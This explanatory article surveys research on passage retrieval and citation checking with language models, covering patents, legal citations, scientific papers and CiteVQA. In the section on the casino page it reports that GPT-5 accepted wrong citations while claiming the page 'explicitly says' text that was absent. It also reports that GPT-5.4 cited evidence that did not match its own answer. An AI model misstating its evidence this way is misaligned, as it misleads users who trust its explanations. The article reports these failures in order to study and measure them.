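The simplest method returns the passages that share the most words with the statement. Search engines usually give rare words more weight. In TF-IDF, a common weighting scheme, a word's weight grows with log(N/n), where N is the number of passages and n is the number that contain the word. If "network" appears in 40 of the email patent's 100 paragraphs and "labels" in two, the weights are log(100/40) = 0.9 and log(100/2) = 3.9. BM25 works similarly but also limits the credit for repeated words and adjusts for passage length.

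TF-IDF gives more weight to words that are rare in the patent, such as "labels". For the feature "mapping the result to labels", this makes a search even more likely to choose paragraph 12, the complaint about labelling, over paragraph 58, which describes the mapping in other words.

Real patent claims can also differ in wording from the paragraphs cited against them. In one opinion that Knappich and colleagues reproduce, a claim requires "obtaining an image of an operator" of an ultrasound machine. The examiner cites a paragraph that lists a camera and a webcam among the machine's sensors. Another feature involves changing the angle or position of a "display", and the cited paragraph describes a processing unit that moves a "monitor".

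Embedding search can handle such differences in vocabulary because it compares numerical representations of the feature and each passage instead of their words. This should help it match "folder" with "labels". But paragraph 45, on how many layers the network has, may score almost as high for "applying a neural network to the tokens" as paragraph 44, which describes feeding the word fragments to the network. The program also processes each paragraph separately, so it can't identify the network in paragraph 44 as the source of the "output" in paragraph 58.

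Long passages are also harder to search. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which the start of a text influenced its embedding more than the middle or end did. If paragraph 58 were a page long and mentioned the folders only in its last line, an embedding search could miss it.

Embedding search is also better at finding one relevant passage than at finding all of them. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) searched 609 news articles for the facts needed to answer questions that draw on several articles. The search found at least one relevant passage far more reliably than it found every passage a question required. Showing that a patent claim lacks novelty similarly requires finding a passage for every feature.

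A language model can instead read the whole document at once. Knappich and colleagues give a model the claim and the earlier patent, and the model splits the claim into features and lists the relevant passages for each. The model can use paragraph 44 to interpret paragraph 58. But it has to handle every feature in one answer, so it may skip one or attach a passage to the wrong feature.

The fourth method has the model read the document once per feature:

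1. A program splits the claim at semicolons and line breaks, or a language model splits it.
2. For each feature, the model receives the full claim and the whole earlier patent. It lists the relevant passages, judges whether the patent discloses the feature fully, partially or not at all, and writes a short summary.
3. The model then receives the claim, the summaries and only the passages it found, and decides whether the claim is novel.

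This gives each feature more attention but makes it easier to miss how the features fit together. If the email patent also described a neural network that reads scanned attachments, a model searching only for "a neural network" might return that paragraph, although that network doesn't process the tokens. Mistakes also carry over, so if the model misses paragraph 58 in the second step, that paragraph won't be included in the third.

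### Results on European patents

Knappich and colleagues scored passage retrieval on 932 rejected claims from FiNE-Patents. The patents cover computing, speech processing, telecommunications and images. The earlier patents average 116 numbered paragraphs, and a model can also cite their abstracts and their own claims.

| Method | Precision, whole claim | Recall, whole claim | F1, whole claim | Precision, by feature | Recall, by feature | F1, by feature |
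|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 6.1 | 16.5 | 7.9 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE-L) | 11.3 | 25.5 | 13.6 | 4.6 | 11.9 | 5.7 |
| Embeddings (Qwen3-Embedding-8B) | 13.7 | 35.7 | 17.4 | 8.3 | 22.7 | 10.6 |
| One reading, Qwen3-30B without reasoning | 21.8 | 39.8 | 24.9 | 13.2 | 27.7 | 16.0 |
| One reading, Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 22.7 | 41.6 | 25.4 | 12.2 | 26.5 | 14.7 |
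| One reading, Qwen3-VL-235B | 20.4 | 52.4 | 26.1 | 13.8 | 36.0 | 17.7 |
| One reading, Qwen3.5-397B | 20.2 | 57.6 | 27.1 | 14.8 | 38.9 | 19.2 |
| Feature by feature, Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 21.5 | 44.9 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 26.2 | 14.9 |
| Feature by feature, Qwen3.5-397B | 20.7 | 56.8 | 27.4 | 17.0 | 39.1 | 20.9 |

Every language model did better than the embedding search, including the smallest one without reasoning. Reasoning made little difference to that model's score for whole claims and slightly lowered its score by feature.

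The F1 scores for whole claims understate how much the larger models improved. From Qwen3-30B to Qwen3.5-397B, F1 rose by less than two points with a single reading. But recall, the share of the examiner's passages that the model found, rose from 41.6% to 57.6%, while precision fell by 2.5 points. Little of this gain shows in F1 because precision was low throughout. The larger model is much better for an examiner who would rather discard a few extra paragraphs than miss the important one.

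Knappich and colleagues tested only models with downloadable weights, because patent offices would struggle to guarantee confidentiality if they sent applications to an outside company. The results therefore don't show how well the strongest commercial models of 2026 would do.

### High recall and low precision

The best model has a precision of 20.7% and a recall of 56.8%, so it returns nearly three passages for each one the examiner cited. If the examiner cited six passages for a claim, the model would return about 16, including three or four of those six. A user would read much less than the whole patent but would miss two or three of the examiner's passages.

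Part of the reason is that patents are repetitive. The same step may appear in the abstract, the summary, the detailed description and the claims. For example, the email patent's first claim might include the word fragments, the neural network and the three folders in a single sentence. A model could reasonably cite that claim for all three features, but examiners seldom cite an earlier patent's claims. Claims make up about 16% of the passages in FiNE-Patents but only 4.8% of the citations.

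The soft scores, which give partial credit for similar wording, provide a rough check on how close the model's extra passages are to the gold ones. Gold passages get full credit, so the remaining credit must come from the others:

average overlap of non-gold passages = (soft precision − precision) / (100 − precision)

This gives (46.2 − 20.7) / 79.3, or 0.32, for the best model and 0.24 for random passages. The model's extra passages are somewhat closer to the gold ones than random passages are. This may be because some of them support the claim, or just because they are on the same subject.

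The number of gold passages per claim also varies greatly, with an average of 11.7 and a standard deviation of 25, so a few claims must have dozens. Examiners probably cited long ranges for these, and a model that returns only the best few paragraphs has lower recall on them.

### What reading feature by feature costs

A single reading used an average of 17,000 input tokens per claim, and reading feature by feature used 129,000, more than seven times as many. The feature-by-feature method took only 2.5 times as long, because the server could process the features in parallel and reuse its work on the earlier patent, which the researchers put at the start of every prompt. A user who pays a commercial provider by the token might pay closer to seven times as much, unless the provider discounts repeated text.

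The extra reading improved retrieval only slightly. For Qwen3.5-397B, F1 by feature rose from 19.2 to 20.9, almost entirely because precision improved, and F1 for whole claims rose by 0.3. For Qwen3-30B, F1 rose by 0.2 by feature and by 0.1 for whole claims. Knappich and colleagues suggest that splitting up the task may give more capable models a larger gain, though two models are not enough to establish a trend.

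Reading feature by feature helped much more with identifying the features that the earlier patent lacks. It raised F1 on this task from 44.7 to 59.7 for the larger model and from 38.6 to 53.7 for the smaller one, so the smaller model reading feature by feature did better than the larger model reading once. A single reading is probably enough to get a list of paragraphs to check, but the slower method is worth considering for someone who needs to know which features are missing.

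### Why 56% and 27.4 are not comparable

GPT-4o chose the right paragraph from five options in 56% of PANORAMA's questions, while Qwen3.5-397B had an F1 of 27.4 on whole documents. The first figure is the share of questions answered correctly, and the second measures how closely a set of passages matched the examiner's set. Comparing them therefore doesn't show how much harder it is to search a whole document.

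If a model returns ten paragraphs of the email patent, including all three gold paragraphs (31, 44 and 58), its recall is 100%, its precision is 30% and its F1 is 46%. The same model might score 100% on PANORAMA by picking the gold paragraph from a list of five.

Correcting for chance gives 0.45 for GPT-4o's result and 0.21 for Qwen's, but the two still aren't comparable because the tests use different models, patent offices and labels. A fairer comparison would have one model pick the single best passage for each feature, first from the whole patent and then from five options. The difference between the two success rates would show how much harder the search makes the task.

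### Searching across court judgments

The published results on LegalPincite come from searching about 12,000 earlier judgments, with roughly 594,000 paragraphs in all, rather than only the judgment that contains the answer. BM25 reached an nDCG of 0.557 over the first ten results. It would probably score higher if it searched only that judgment.

Rampisela and colleagues also tried to improve the results with rerankers, which are models that reorder the results of a first search. They took the top 50 paragraphs from TF-IDF for 69 queries that legal experts had reviewed, and had three rerankers sort them again. All three lowered the score:

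| Method | nDCG over the first ten results |
|---|---|
| TF-IDF alone | 0.625 |
| TF-IDF, then BGE (general-purpose) | 0.583 |
| TF-IDF, then LegalBERT (trained on EU legal texts) | 0.456 |
| TF-IDF, then SAILER (trained on legal cases) | 0.430 |

With 69 queries, BGE's small deficit could be due to chance, but the other two deficits are probably too large for that. BGE may have come closest because it processes the query and the candidate paragraph together, while the other two convert each into numbers separately. None of the three is a large language model, and the researchers did not train any of them for this task, so the results are weak evidence of how a current language model would do.

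Word matching was harder to beat here than in FiNE-Patents, where embeddings scored 17.4 and word overlap 13.6. This is probably because courts tend to restate a rule in words close to the earlier judgment's, while the writer of a patent claim may never have seen the earlier patent and has no reason to use its vocabulary.

### Early results on scientific papers

Scores were also low in CL-SciSumm, the competitions on tracing citing sentences back to the cited paper. The 2016 winner used TF-IDF, returned three sentences per citation and had an F1 of 13.7%. *Identifying Reference Spans* (Moraes, Baki and colleagues, 2017), by the system's developers, gives an example of a citation it could not handle. The citing sentence uses "anaphora resolution" for what the cited paper calls "pronoun resolution".

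They tried to fix this by adding synonyms from a dictionary database. Adding synonyms to both the citing sentence and the cited paper created too much noise, but adding them only to the citing sentence raised F1 to 14.1%. Combining TF-IDF with a model of the topics in computational linguistics raised F1 to 14.8%.

People also found the task hard. Three people scored 5.7%, 13.5% and 28.0% when Moraes and colleagues gave them the citations to three of the papers, with few instructions. Two of them had sometimes selected more than ten sentences for one citation. When the researchers replaced those long answers with the paper's title, the two lower scores rose to 21.5% and 19.5%. The best versions of their program scored 16% to 17% on the same papers, not far below those two revised scores.

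Jaidka and colleagues report that the best of ten teams scored 14.5% in 2018. In 2019, the organisers reused the test papers and added about 1,000 training papers that software had labelled by matching similar sentences. Such labels favour similar wording, which TF-IDF already detects. The best score that year was 12.6%, according to Chandrasekaran and colleagues.

### Rewriting the statement before searching

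A scientist's citing sentence often makes a poor search query because it mixes what the cited paper found with the scientist's own comments. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding before verifying*, had GPT-5-mini rewrite the sentence before searching. Suppose the original reads: "Offices waste hours on email, but Smith (2020) sorted 95% of messages correctly with a neural network, passing the rest to staff, so automation will soon pay for itself." The model rewrites it in three steps:

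1. It keeps only the part that the citation is supposed to support, dropping the wasted hours and the prediction about costs.
2. It makes the cited study the subject, so the sentence begins with "The study" instead of "Smith (2020)".
3. It joins the separate assertions with "and", giving "The study sorted 95% of messages correctly with a neural network and passed the rest to staff."

GPT-5-mini then receives the rewritten statement and every sentence of the cited paper, and returns up to ten sentences relevant to the statement. For comparison, the researchers ran a conventional search, in which BM25 found up to 1,000 candidates and a reranker kept the best 25. They tested both methods on citations in information and library science. Experts had marked an average of about seven supporting sentences for each citation.

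| Search method | Statement | Recall | F1 | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 and reranker | Original | 37.9% | 16.6% | 0.46 |
| BM25 and reranker | Rewritten | 45.4% | 19.7% | 0.57 |
| GPT-5-mini | Original | 50.1% | 46.0% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5-mini | Rewritten | 64.4% | 61.7% | 0.81 |

Rewriting improved every score and raised the language model's recall about twice as much as the conventional search's. The difference in F1 between the two methods is partly an artefact, because the conventional search keeps 25 sentences, and when only seven are correct its precision can't exceed 28%. Recall gives a fairer comparison, and GPT-5-mini's was higher even though it could return at most ten sentences.

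The search cost about one cent per citation because GPT-5-mini had to read the whole paper, and the rewriting cost a tenth of that. The researchers used the same model for both steps and tested only one field of research, so the gain may be different with other models or in other fields.

Rewriting can also remove the error a checker is looking for. If the citing author wrongly attributes a broad generalisation to Smith, the rewriting step might treat it as the citing author's own comment and delete it. The search would then find good support for the rest of the sentence, and the citation would look sound. Anyone checking citations this way should compare the rewritten statement with the original.

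### Tying returned text to the source

A language model that quotes its evidence may shorten or paraphrase it. He and colleagues therefore use a program to match each returned sentence to a sentence in the paper. The program first looks for an identical sentence, then for one that contains the returned text or is contained in it, and finally for one that shares enough of its words. In the last step, it accepts the best match only if it is clearly better than the second-best. Fewer than 0.1% of the returned sentences failed all three steps, and the program discarded them.

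Suppose the paper says "The network did not sort invoices reliably" and the model returns "The network did sort invoices reliably". The last step would probably match the two, and the program would pass on the paper's original sentence, including the "not". Matching guarantees that the evidence exists in the source, but doesn't show whether it supports the statement.

Knappich and colleagues ask the model for passage numbers, which avoids altered quotations because the program can look up the text. But if the model mistypes a number, the program retrieves a different passage, whereas a quotation with a mistyped word usually still has enough correct text to find the original. A tester could ask for both the number and the passage's first few words, and check that they match.

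### Wording, length and position

Developers often test how well models handle long inputs by hiding a sentence in irrelevant text and asking a question about it. According to *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026), recent models pass simple versions of this test easily, but they still rely heavily on matching words and do much worse when the relevant information is scattered across the text.

NoLiMa, short for "No Literal Matching", is a harder version in which the question and the hidden sentence share almost no keywords. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the hidden sentence is that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden, so the model has to know that the opera house is there. Matching "labels" to three named folders is a similar problem.

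Low word overlap makes long inputs much harder for small models. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) compares accuracy on NoLiMa with accuracy on an ordinary question-answering task:

| Model and task | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7% | 27.2% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary questions | 86.4% | 80.8% | 77.0% |
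| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6% | 10.3% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary questions | 85.2% | 77.0% | 75.4% |

The average FiNE-Patents prompt has 17,000 tokens, so a small model could already have trouble with a typical patent. These models are far smaller than the leading ones of December 2026, but size does not fully explain the drop. The paper's proposed method, which changes how a model handles positions in the text, raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at 32,000 tokens from 17.2% to 29.1%.

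The kind of surrounding text matters as well as the amount. *UNREAL* (2026) reports that wrong passages selected by a search lowered NoLiMa scores more than the same number of random passages, even though the right passage was always present. The difference grew with the number of passages. A patent is a hard case because nearly all its paragraphs are about the same invention.

A long input can also make a model worse at using a passage after finding it. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, solved fewer problems as researchers inserted more essay text between the evidence and the question, even when the models could reproduce the evidence exactly. This supports giving the model only the retrieved passages when it has to make a judgment, as in the last step of the feature-by-feature method.

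Where a fact appears in a long input now matters much less than it used to. Researchers reported in 2023 that models such as GPT-3.5 often missed facts in the middle of a long input, an effect known as "lost in the middle". *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025) found no such effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash on simple factual questions. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues placed the document with the answer at five positions among 20 documents. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 6.8 for the small Qwen3-1.7B.

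With 500 questions per language, chance alone could produce a gap of a point or two, so the larger models may have had almost no position bias in English. DeepSeek-V4's gap was 6.2 points in Arabic, so testers working in other languages should not rely on the English results. Li and colleagues also found that models with extended reasoning had almost no position bias.

These experiments control where the answer is, which a test on real documents normally can't do. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) points out that a natural document determines the position of the evidence, so a failure may be due to either position or content. In a patent, the early paragraphs tend to cover background and the later ones details, so lower recall for late passages would not prove that the model is worse at finding text near the end. A tester could separate the effects of position and content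 by adding 100 paragraphs from an unrelated patent, first before the email patent and then after it. This would move the gold paragraphs from the second half of the input to the first without changing their content or the total length.

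## Checking whether a cited page supports a statement

When a citation names a page, a model only has to judge whether that page supports the statement. In a study published in August 2026, Verma tested models on this task by altering real citations in US court opinions and legal briefs. The models caught almost every citation to a wrong case, but when the case was right and only the page was wrong, they missed between a sixth and almost two-thirds of the errors.

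### Three grades of error

Along with the citing paragraph, the model receives the cited page, or the whole judgment if the citation has no page number. It answers yes or no and gives a reason. Verma used only citations that a writer offers as direct support, and left out those that recount a case's history or add background. He treated the original citations as sound and made wrong ones in three ways:

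1. He replaced the citation with one from an unrelated document.
2. He replaced it with another case cited earlier in the same document.
3. He kept the case and changed only the page number.

In one of Verma's illustrations, a lawyer cites page 105 of a judgment for the rule that the government must give notice before it takes something away. Verma then changes the citation to page 112, where the court discusses remedies.

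A model can reject a citation to an unrelated case from its subject alone. The second kind of error is harder to detect because the replacement often concerns the same area of law. When the case is right but the page is wrong, the parties, the dispute and often the statute are the same, so the subject is almost no help. The model has to compare the page's text with the lawyer's statement.

### Results for fourteen configurations

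Verma tested thirteen models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning. The table gives the percentage of citations each one flagged, where a flag on a sound citation is a false alarm.

| Model | Unrelated case, opinions | Case from same document, opinions | Wrong page, opinions | False alarms, opinions | Wrong page, briefs | False alarms, briefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8 | 91.6 | 60.6 | 34.9 | 79.6 | 50.8 |
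| GPT-5.4 (reasoning) | 99.8 | 90.3 | 59.8 | 13.1 | 82.0 | 14.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.9 | 84.8 | 59.5 | 43.7 | 71.8 | 52.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.9 | 83.2 | 59.2 | 11.9 | 74.8 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.5 | 84.4 | 58.3 | 11.9 | 82.7 | 16.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7 | 88.5 | 56.3 | 11.0 | 82.7 | 11.9 |
| GPT-5 | 99.6 | 87.5 | 55.5 | 11.6 | 77.0 | 14.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.6 | 90.2 | 48.5 | 15.6 | 64.0 | 14.6 |
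| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.2 | 88.6 | 47.9 | 12.8 | 68.6 | 28.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.8 | 93.0 | 44.3 | 7.7 | 64.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 96.2 | 74.6 | 43.6 | 9.8 | 59.0 | 13.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 94.8 | 76.3 | 42.0 | 20.0 | 59.2 | 19.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.6 | 73.6 | 38.4 | 11.2 | 51.5 | 16.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2 | 81.2 | 36.5 | 4.1 | 54.0 | 5.4 |

In both opinions and briefs, the models detected 93% to 100% of citations to unrelated cases. They detected 37% to 61% of wrong pages in opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. All of these models are older than the leading ones of December 2026.

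Every model did better on briefs. Verma suggests that briefs may state narrower propositions, which would make a wrong page easier to spot, but he did not measure this. The brief data contains only 145 citations with page numbers, and probably about 100 of them were in the test. The margin of error is therefore as much as ten percentage points, which is too wide to rank the best models on briefs.

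Verma also tried a fourth alteration on about 70 citations, replacing the correct case with one that the correct case criticises or distinguishes (explains why it does not apply). Every model caught a larger share of these errors than of wrong pages in opinions, although Verma suggests that they may be even harder to detect.

### Caught errors and false alarms

The share of errors a model catches means little without its false-alarm rate, because a model that flagged every citation would catch every error. GPT-4o caught the largest share of wrong pages in opinions (60.6%), but it also flagged 34.9% of the sound citations. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 36.5% but flagged 4.1% of the sound ones.

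Suppose a document has 100 citations and 10 of them give the wrong page. The expected number of correct flags is 10 times the share of errors caught, and the expected number of false alarms is 90 times the false-alarm rate:

| Model | Flags raised | Flags that are right | Share right | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.3 | 3.6 | 50% | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.4 (reasoning) | 17.8 | 6.0 | 34% | 4.0 |
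| GPT-4o | 37.5 | 6.1 | 16% | 3.9 |

Random flags would be right 10% of the time, so GPT-4o's flags are only slightly better than random ones. GPT-5.4 finds almost as many errors with fewer than half the flags. The choice between GPT-5.4 and Claude is less clear. A lawyer using GPT-5.4 would have to check about ten more citations than one using Claude to find two or three more errors, which is probably worthwhile before filing a brief.

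Ten wrong citations in 100 is a plausible rate, at least in medicine. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies of medical publications and estimated that 16.9% of references misrepresent their source and 8.0% misrepresent it seriously. If only 2 citations in 100 were wrong, 15% of Claude's flags and 3% of GPT-4o's would be right.

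A model can catch more errors because it distinguishes good citations from bad ones better, or merely because it objects more readily. A measure from signal-detection theory, d′ ("d-prime"), helps to separate the two:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. If a model's doubt scores for sound and unsound citations follow two bell curves of equal width, d′ stays the same when the only change is a lower threshold for objecting.

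On opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 has a d′ of −0.35 − (−1.74) = 1.39, and GPT-4o has 0.27 − (−0.39) = 0.66. Claude therefore tells the two kinds of citation apart much better, although it catches the fewest errors. GPT-5.4 with reasoning and all three Gemini models also have a d′ of about 1.4. They catch 56% to 60% of the errors while Claude catches 36.5%, mostly because Claude objects less readily.

These calculations assume that Verma's false-alarm rate holds for citations with page numbers, but that rate apparently covers all sound citations, including those for which the model read the whole judgment.

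### The casino page

One of the opinions describes the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, under which warnings to investors can keep an optimistic forecast from being misleading. The opinion cites page 364 of a judgment in a securities case about a Trump casino for its statement that the doctrine reflects the "unremarkable proposition that statements must be analyzed in context". Verma changed the page to 371, where the court describes the prospectus's warnings of intense competition among Atlantic City casinos.

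GPT-5 accepted the citation and explained that the case "explicitly says" that a court must consider an alleged misrepresentation "within the context in which it was communicated". Page 371 contains no such sentence. It does describe the kind of warning that the doctrine is about, and GPT-5 apparently treated that as sufficient support.

In about two-thirds of the wrong-page errors that GPT-5 missed, its explanation also used "expressly states" or "explicitly says" for something that was not on the page. A lawyer who read only the explanation would have no reason to doubt it.

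Some of this wording may come from the model's memory of the case. For example, GPT-5 accepted a wrong page of *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* on the grounds that, according to the page, an agency need not justify its decisions "in any particular manner or with artistic refinement". The Supreme Court did write those words in *Chenery*, but on another page. If a famous judgment was in a model's training data, the model may accept a page because the case supports the statement, even though that page doesn't.

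Most of the wrong-page citations accompany a verbatim quotation. In 92% of those that GPT-5 missed, the quotation was absent from the page, so an ordinary text search could have caught them. *Verifiable by Construction* uses such a search on medical answers. A program first checks that the quoted words appear in the cited section, allowing for omissions and small differences in form. If they do, a model judges whether they support the statement. A legal version would also have to allow for bracketed changes such as "[I]t is the duty".

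### More reasoning and a stricter prompt

Extended reasoning helped GPT-5.4. On opinions, it caught 59.8% of wrong pages with extended reasoning and 48.5% without. False alarms fell from 15.6% to 13.1%, and d′ rose from 0.97 to 1.37. On briefs, it caught 82% instead of 64%, with almost no change in false alarms. Verma compared the two settings for this model only.

He also wrote a stricter prompt based on the failures he had found. It tells the model to check that any quoted words appear in the text, judge the cited page rather than the whole case, and distinguish a page that supports the statement from one that only shares its topic. It also tells the model not to write that a page "expressly states" something unless the page contains the words or a close paraphrase.

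With this prompt, every model caught a larger share of wrong pages, by 10 to 28 percentage points on opinions and 7 to 36 on briefs, but also raised more false alarms. Verma concludes that the prompt made the models more likely to flag pages in general, but no better at telling wrong pages from right ones. The table shows results on opinions for six configurations, including the share of flags that would be right if, as before, 10% of citations were wrong.

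| Model | Errors caught (%) | False alarms (%) | Flags that are right (%) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5 → 51.5 | 4.1 → 5.1 | 50 → 53 | 1.39 → 1.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3 → 67.7 | 11.0 → 13.7 | 36 → 35 | 1.39 → 1.55 |
| GPT-5.4 (reasoning) | 59.8 → 73.2 | 13.1 → 19.5 | 34 → 29 | 1.37 → 1.48 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.4 → 66.2 | 11.2 → 22.7 | 28 → 24 | 0.92 → 1.17 |
| GPT-4o | 60.6 → 77.5 | 34.9 → 49.3 | 16 → 15 | 0.66 → 0.77 |
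| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2 → 77.9 | 11.9 → 36.4 | 36 → 19 | 1.41 → 1.12 |

Verma's conclusion fits Gemini 2.5 Flash but is too negative about most of the other models. On opinions, d′ rose for 12 of the 14 configurations, which suggests they became somewhat better at telling good citations from bad. They also flagged citations more readily, and for every model except Claude Opus 4.6, a smaller share of flags would be correct. For GPT-5.4, reasoning raised d′ about twice as much as the stricter prompt did.

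The prompt may help less on new documents, because Verma designed it after studying errors on the test, and its worked example of a wrong page is one of the test's citations.

### Are the wrong pages really wrong?

A changed page number may still lead to a page that supports the statement, because a judgment may state a rule in its introduction and again in its analysis, and an argument can run over several pages. Verma's published examples move the page by three to seven, so this is less likely than with adjacent pages, but still possible. In 8% of the cases with a quotation where GPT-5 missed the error, the quoted words did appear on the supposedly wrong page, so the model may have been right to accept it.

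To check his labels, Verma asked three legal analysts to judge 23 citations from each set, some original and some altered. On average, they agreed with his labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. These figures combine sound citations with all kinds of errors, so they are weaker evidence about wrong pages than they seem. The analysts also had the full cited document, while the models had only the page.

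Mislabelled pages probably explain only part of the models' failures. Suppose 12% of the "wrong" pages in opinions actually support the statement, and GPT-5.4 with reasoning correctly accepted all of those. It would have caught 59.8 of the 88 real errors in every 100 pages labelled wrong, or 68%. On the more generous assumption that all the disagreement concerned altered citations and these made up half the sample, 24% of them would be sound, and GPT-5.4 would have caught 79% of the real errors, still missing about one in five.

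Some of the original citations may also be wrong, and the test then counts a correct flag as a false alarm. *Who Checks the Citations?* reports more than ten slips in real appellate briefs written before chatbots were widespread, including a citation to page 67 instead of page 68.

### When the model has to find the page itself

*Who Checks the Citations?* also tested wrong page numbers, but with agents, which are models that can search and read documents in several steps. The agents had to look up each case in free databases. The GPT-5 agent caught every non-existent case and 95% of quotations with a word or two changed, but only 53% (±16 points) of wrong page numbers. About 20% of the court judgments that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, so the 53% reflects missing information as well as the agent's mistakes, and does not confirm Verma's similar figures.

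Here too, the agent that caught more errors also raised more false alarms. Across all kinds of error, the GPT-5 agent caught 84%, and 41% of its flags were right. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, running Opus 4.8, caught 63%, and 76% of its flags were right. Both agents' flags would be right less often in an ordinary brief, where a smaller share of citations is wrong than the roughly one quarter in this dataset.

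### Similar tests in science and medicine

In *How Are Citations Wrong?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6.1-sol and Claude-Sonnet-5.5, on 1,453 scientific citations. The models had to label each citation as correct or as one of nine kinds of error. Unlike Verma, who changes the page, they created most of the errors by changing the statement and keeping the passage, for example by altering a number or turning a finding about Twitter into one about all social media.

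Liu and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.92 to 0.97 for models with reasoning switched on, after merging the nine kinds of error into one. These averages are inconsistent with their other results. Merging the errors does not affect the F1 for correct citations, which is 0.82 for GPT-6.1-sol. Even a perfect F1 for incorrect citations would bring that model's average to only 0.91, but they report 0.93. All eight models have the same problem. The F1 for correct citations, which ranges from 0.78 to 0.86, is probably a safer guide.

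In about 45% of the incorrect citations, the passage doesn't support the statement at all. The models identified these best, with an F1 of 0.92 to 0.99. They did far worse on partial support (0.19 to 0.43) and overgeneralisation (0.28 to 0.53). A model can score low on these even if it doesn't accept the citation, because it may detect an error but classify it as the wrong type.

Some mistakes came from being too lenient or too strict. One paper had 278 more annotations than an earlier one, and the citing sentence gave the difference as 300. Claude-Sonnet-5.5 calculated the difference correctly but accepted 300 as a reasonable approximation. GPT-6.1-sol rejected a different citation because the passage did not mention "user questions", although the annotators thought it implied them. A tester should specify in the instructions how to handle such cases, since otherwise the standard will vary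 between models.

He and colleagues tested language models on real citations in information science that experts had graded as accurate, slightly wrong or seriously wrong. GPT-5-mini had the highest average F1, at 0.75 with evidence chosen by people and 0.69 with evidence found automatically. The test has only 144 citations, so the difference between those two scores could be due to chance.

*OpenBioRQ* (2026) used a model to check citations from biomedical research agents. The model judged that 15.9% of the citations to real papers did not support the statement. It read only titles and abstracts, so it may have rejected citations whose support was in the body of the paper. In a small check, non-experts flagged fewer citations and agreed only weakly to moderately with the model (kappas of 0.29 and 0.51).

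A flag rate like this can be much higher than the true error rate. If a tester knows how often the judge catches errors and raises false alarms, the true rate is easy to estimate:

true error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share of errors caught − false-alarm rate)

For example, if the judge caught 95% of bad citations and wrongly flagged 10% of good ones, a flag rate of 15.9% would mean that only about 7% of the citations were bad.

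## Answering a question and citing its source together

A model asked to answer a question about a document and mark its evidence can answer correctly but mark the wrong evidence. Ma and colleagues tested 20 models for this on CiteVQA in May 2026. GPT-5.4 had the highest answer score, 87.1 out of 100, but its score fell to 59.0 when the evidence also had to be right. Part of the shortfall comes from requiring models to give the evidence's coordinates on the page. Six open models found far more of the evidence when they could quote it instead.

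### Two correct answers about a contract

One CiteVQA question asks for the hourly rates of the technical lead and the programmer in each of a contract's five optional one-year renewals. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 both gave all ten rates correctly, starting with $170 for the technical lead. Gemini marked the table of rates for the renewal years as its source. GPT-5.4 marked another pricing table, in which the first-year rate is $145.

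Both models get full marks on a test that scores only answers. But a user who checks GPT-5.4's evidence finds $145 instead of the $170 in its answer, and may reject the answer even though it is correct.

Such mismatches may arise because a model answers from its training and then looks for something to cite, or because it confuses two similar tables. It may also identify the table it used but fail to give the table's position in numbers.

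In CiteVQA, the model receives images of the pages. For each piece of evidence, it must return a page number and the coordinates of a box's corners, on a scale from 0 to 1000. The box must enclose a whole paragraph, table, figure or note. Of the 1,897 questions, 987 come with a single PDF. The other 910 come with several, so the model also has to find the right document.

### Strict Attributed Accuracy

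The main score, Strict Attributed Accuracy (SAA), combines three others:

- **Answer score:** a judging model compares the answer with the reference answer and grades it from 0 to 5.
- **Relevance:** the judge looks at the marked regions and grades from 0 to 5 how well they support the answer.
- **Recall:** the share of crucial elements (those whose masking made a model fail) that the boxes match. A box matches an element if the area they share is at least half the total area they cover.

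SAA = 1 if answer score ≥ 4 and (relevance ≥ 4 or recall ≥ 0.6), and 0 otherwise

For the contract question, the scores were:

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer score | 5 | 5 |
| Relevance | 5 | 1 |
| Recall | 1 | 0 |
| SAA | 1 | 0 |

The recall threshold is stricter than it looks for questions with one or two crucial elements, because they require all of them. A model can also pass on relevance. On a question about the electronic energy gap of niobium dioxide, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched only half of the crucial evidence but passed with a relevance of 4.

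The recall route doesn't penalise extra boxes, so a model that answered correctly and boxed every element on every page would pass. A tester should therefore also report precision, which was 59.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

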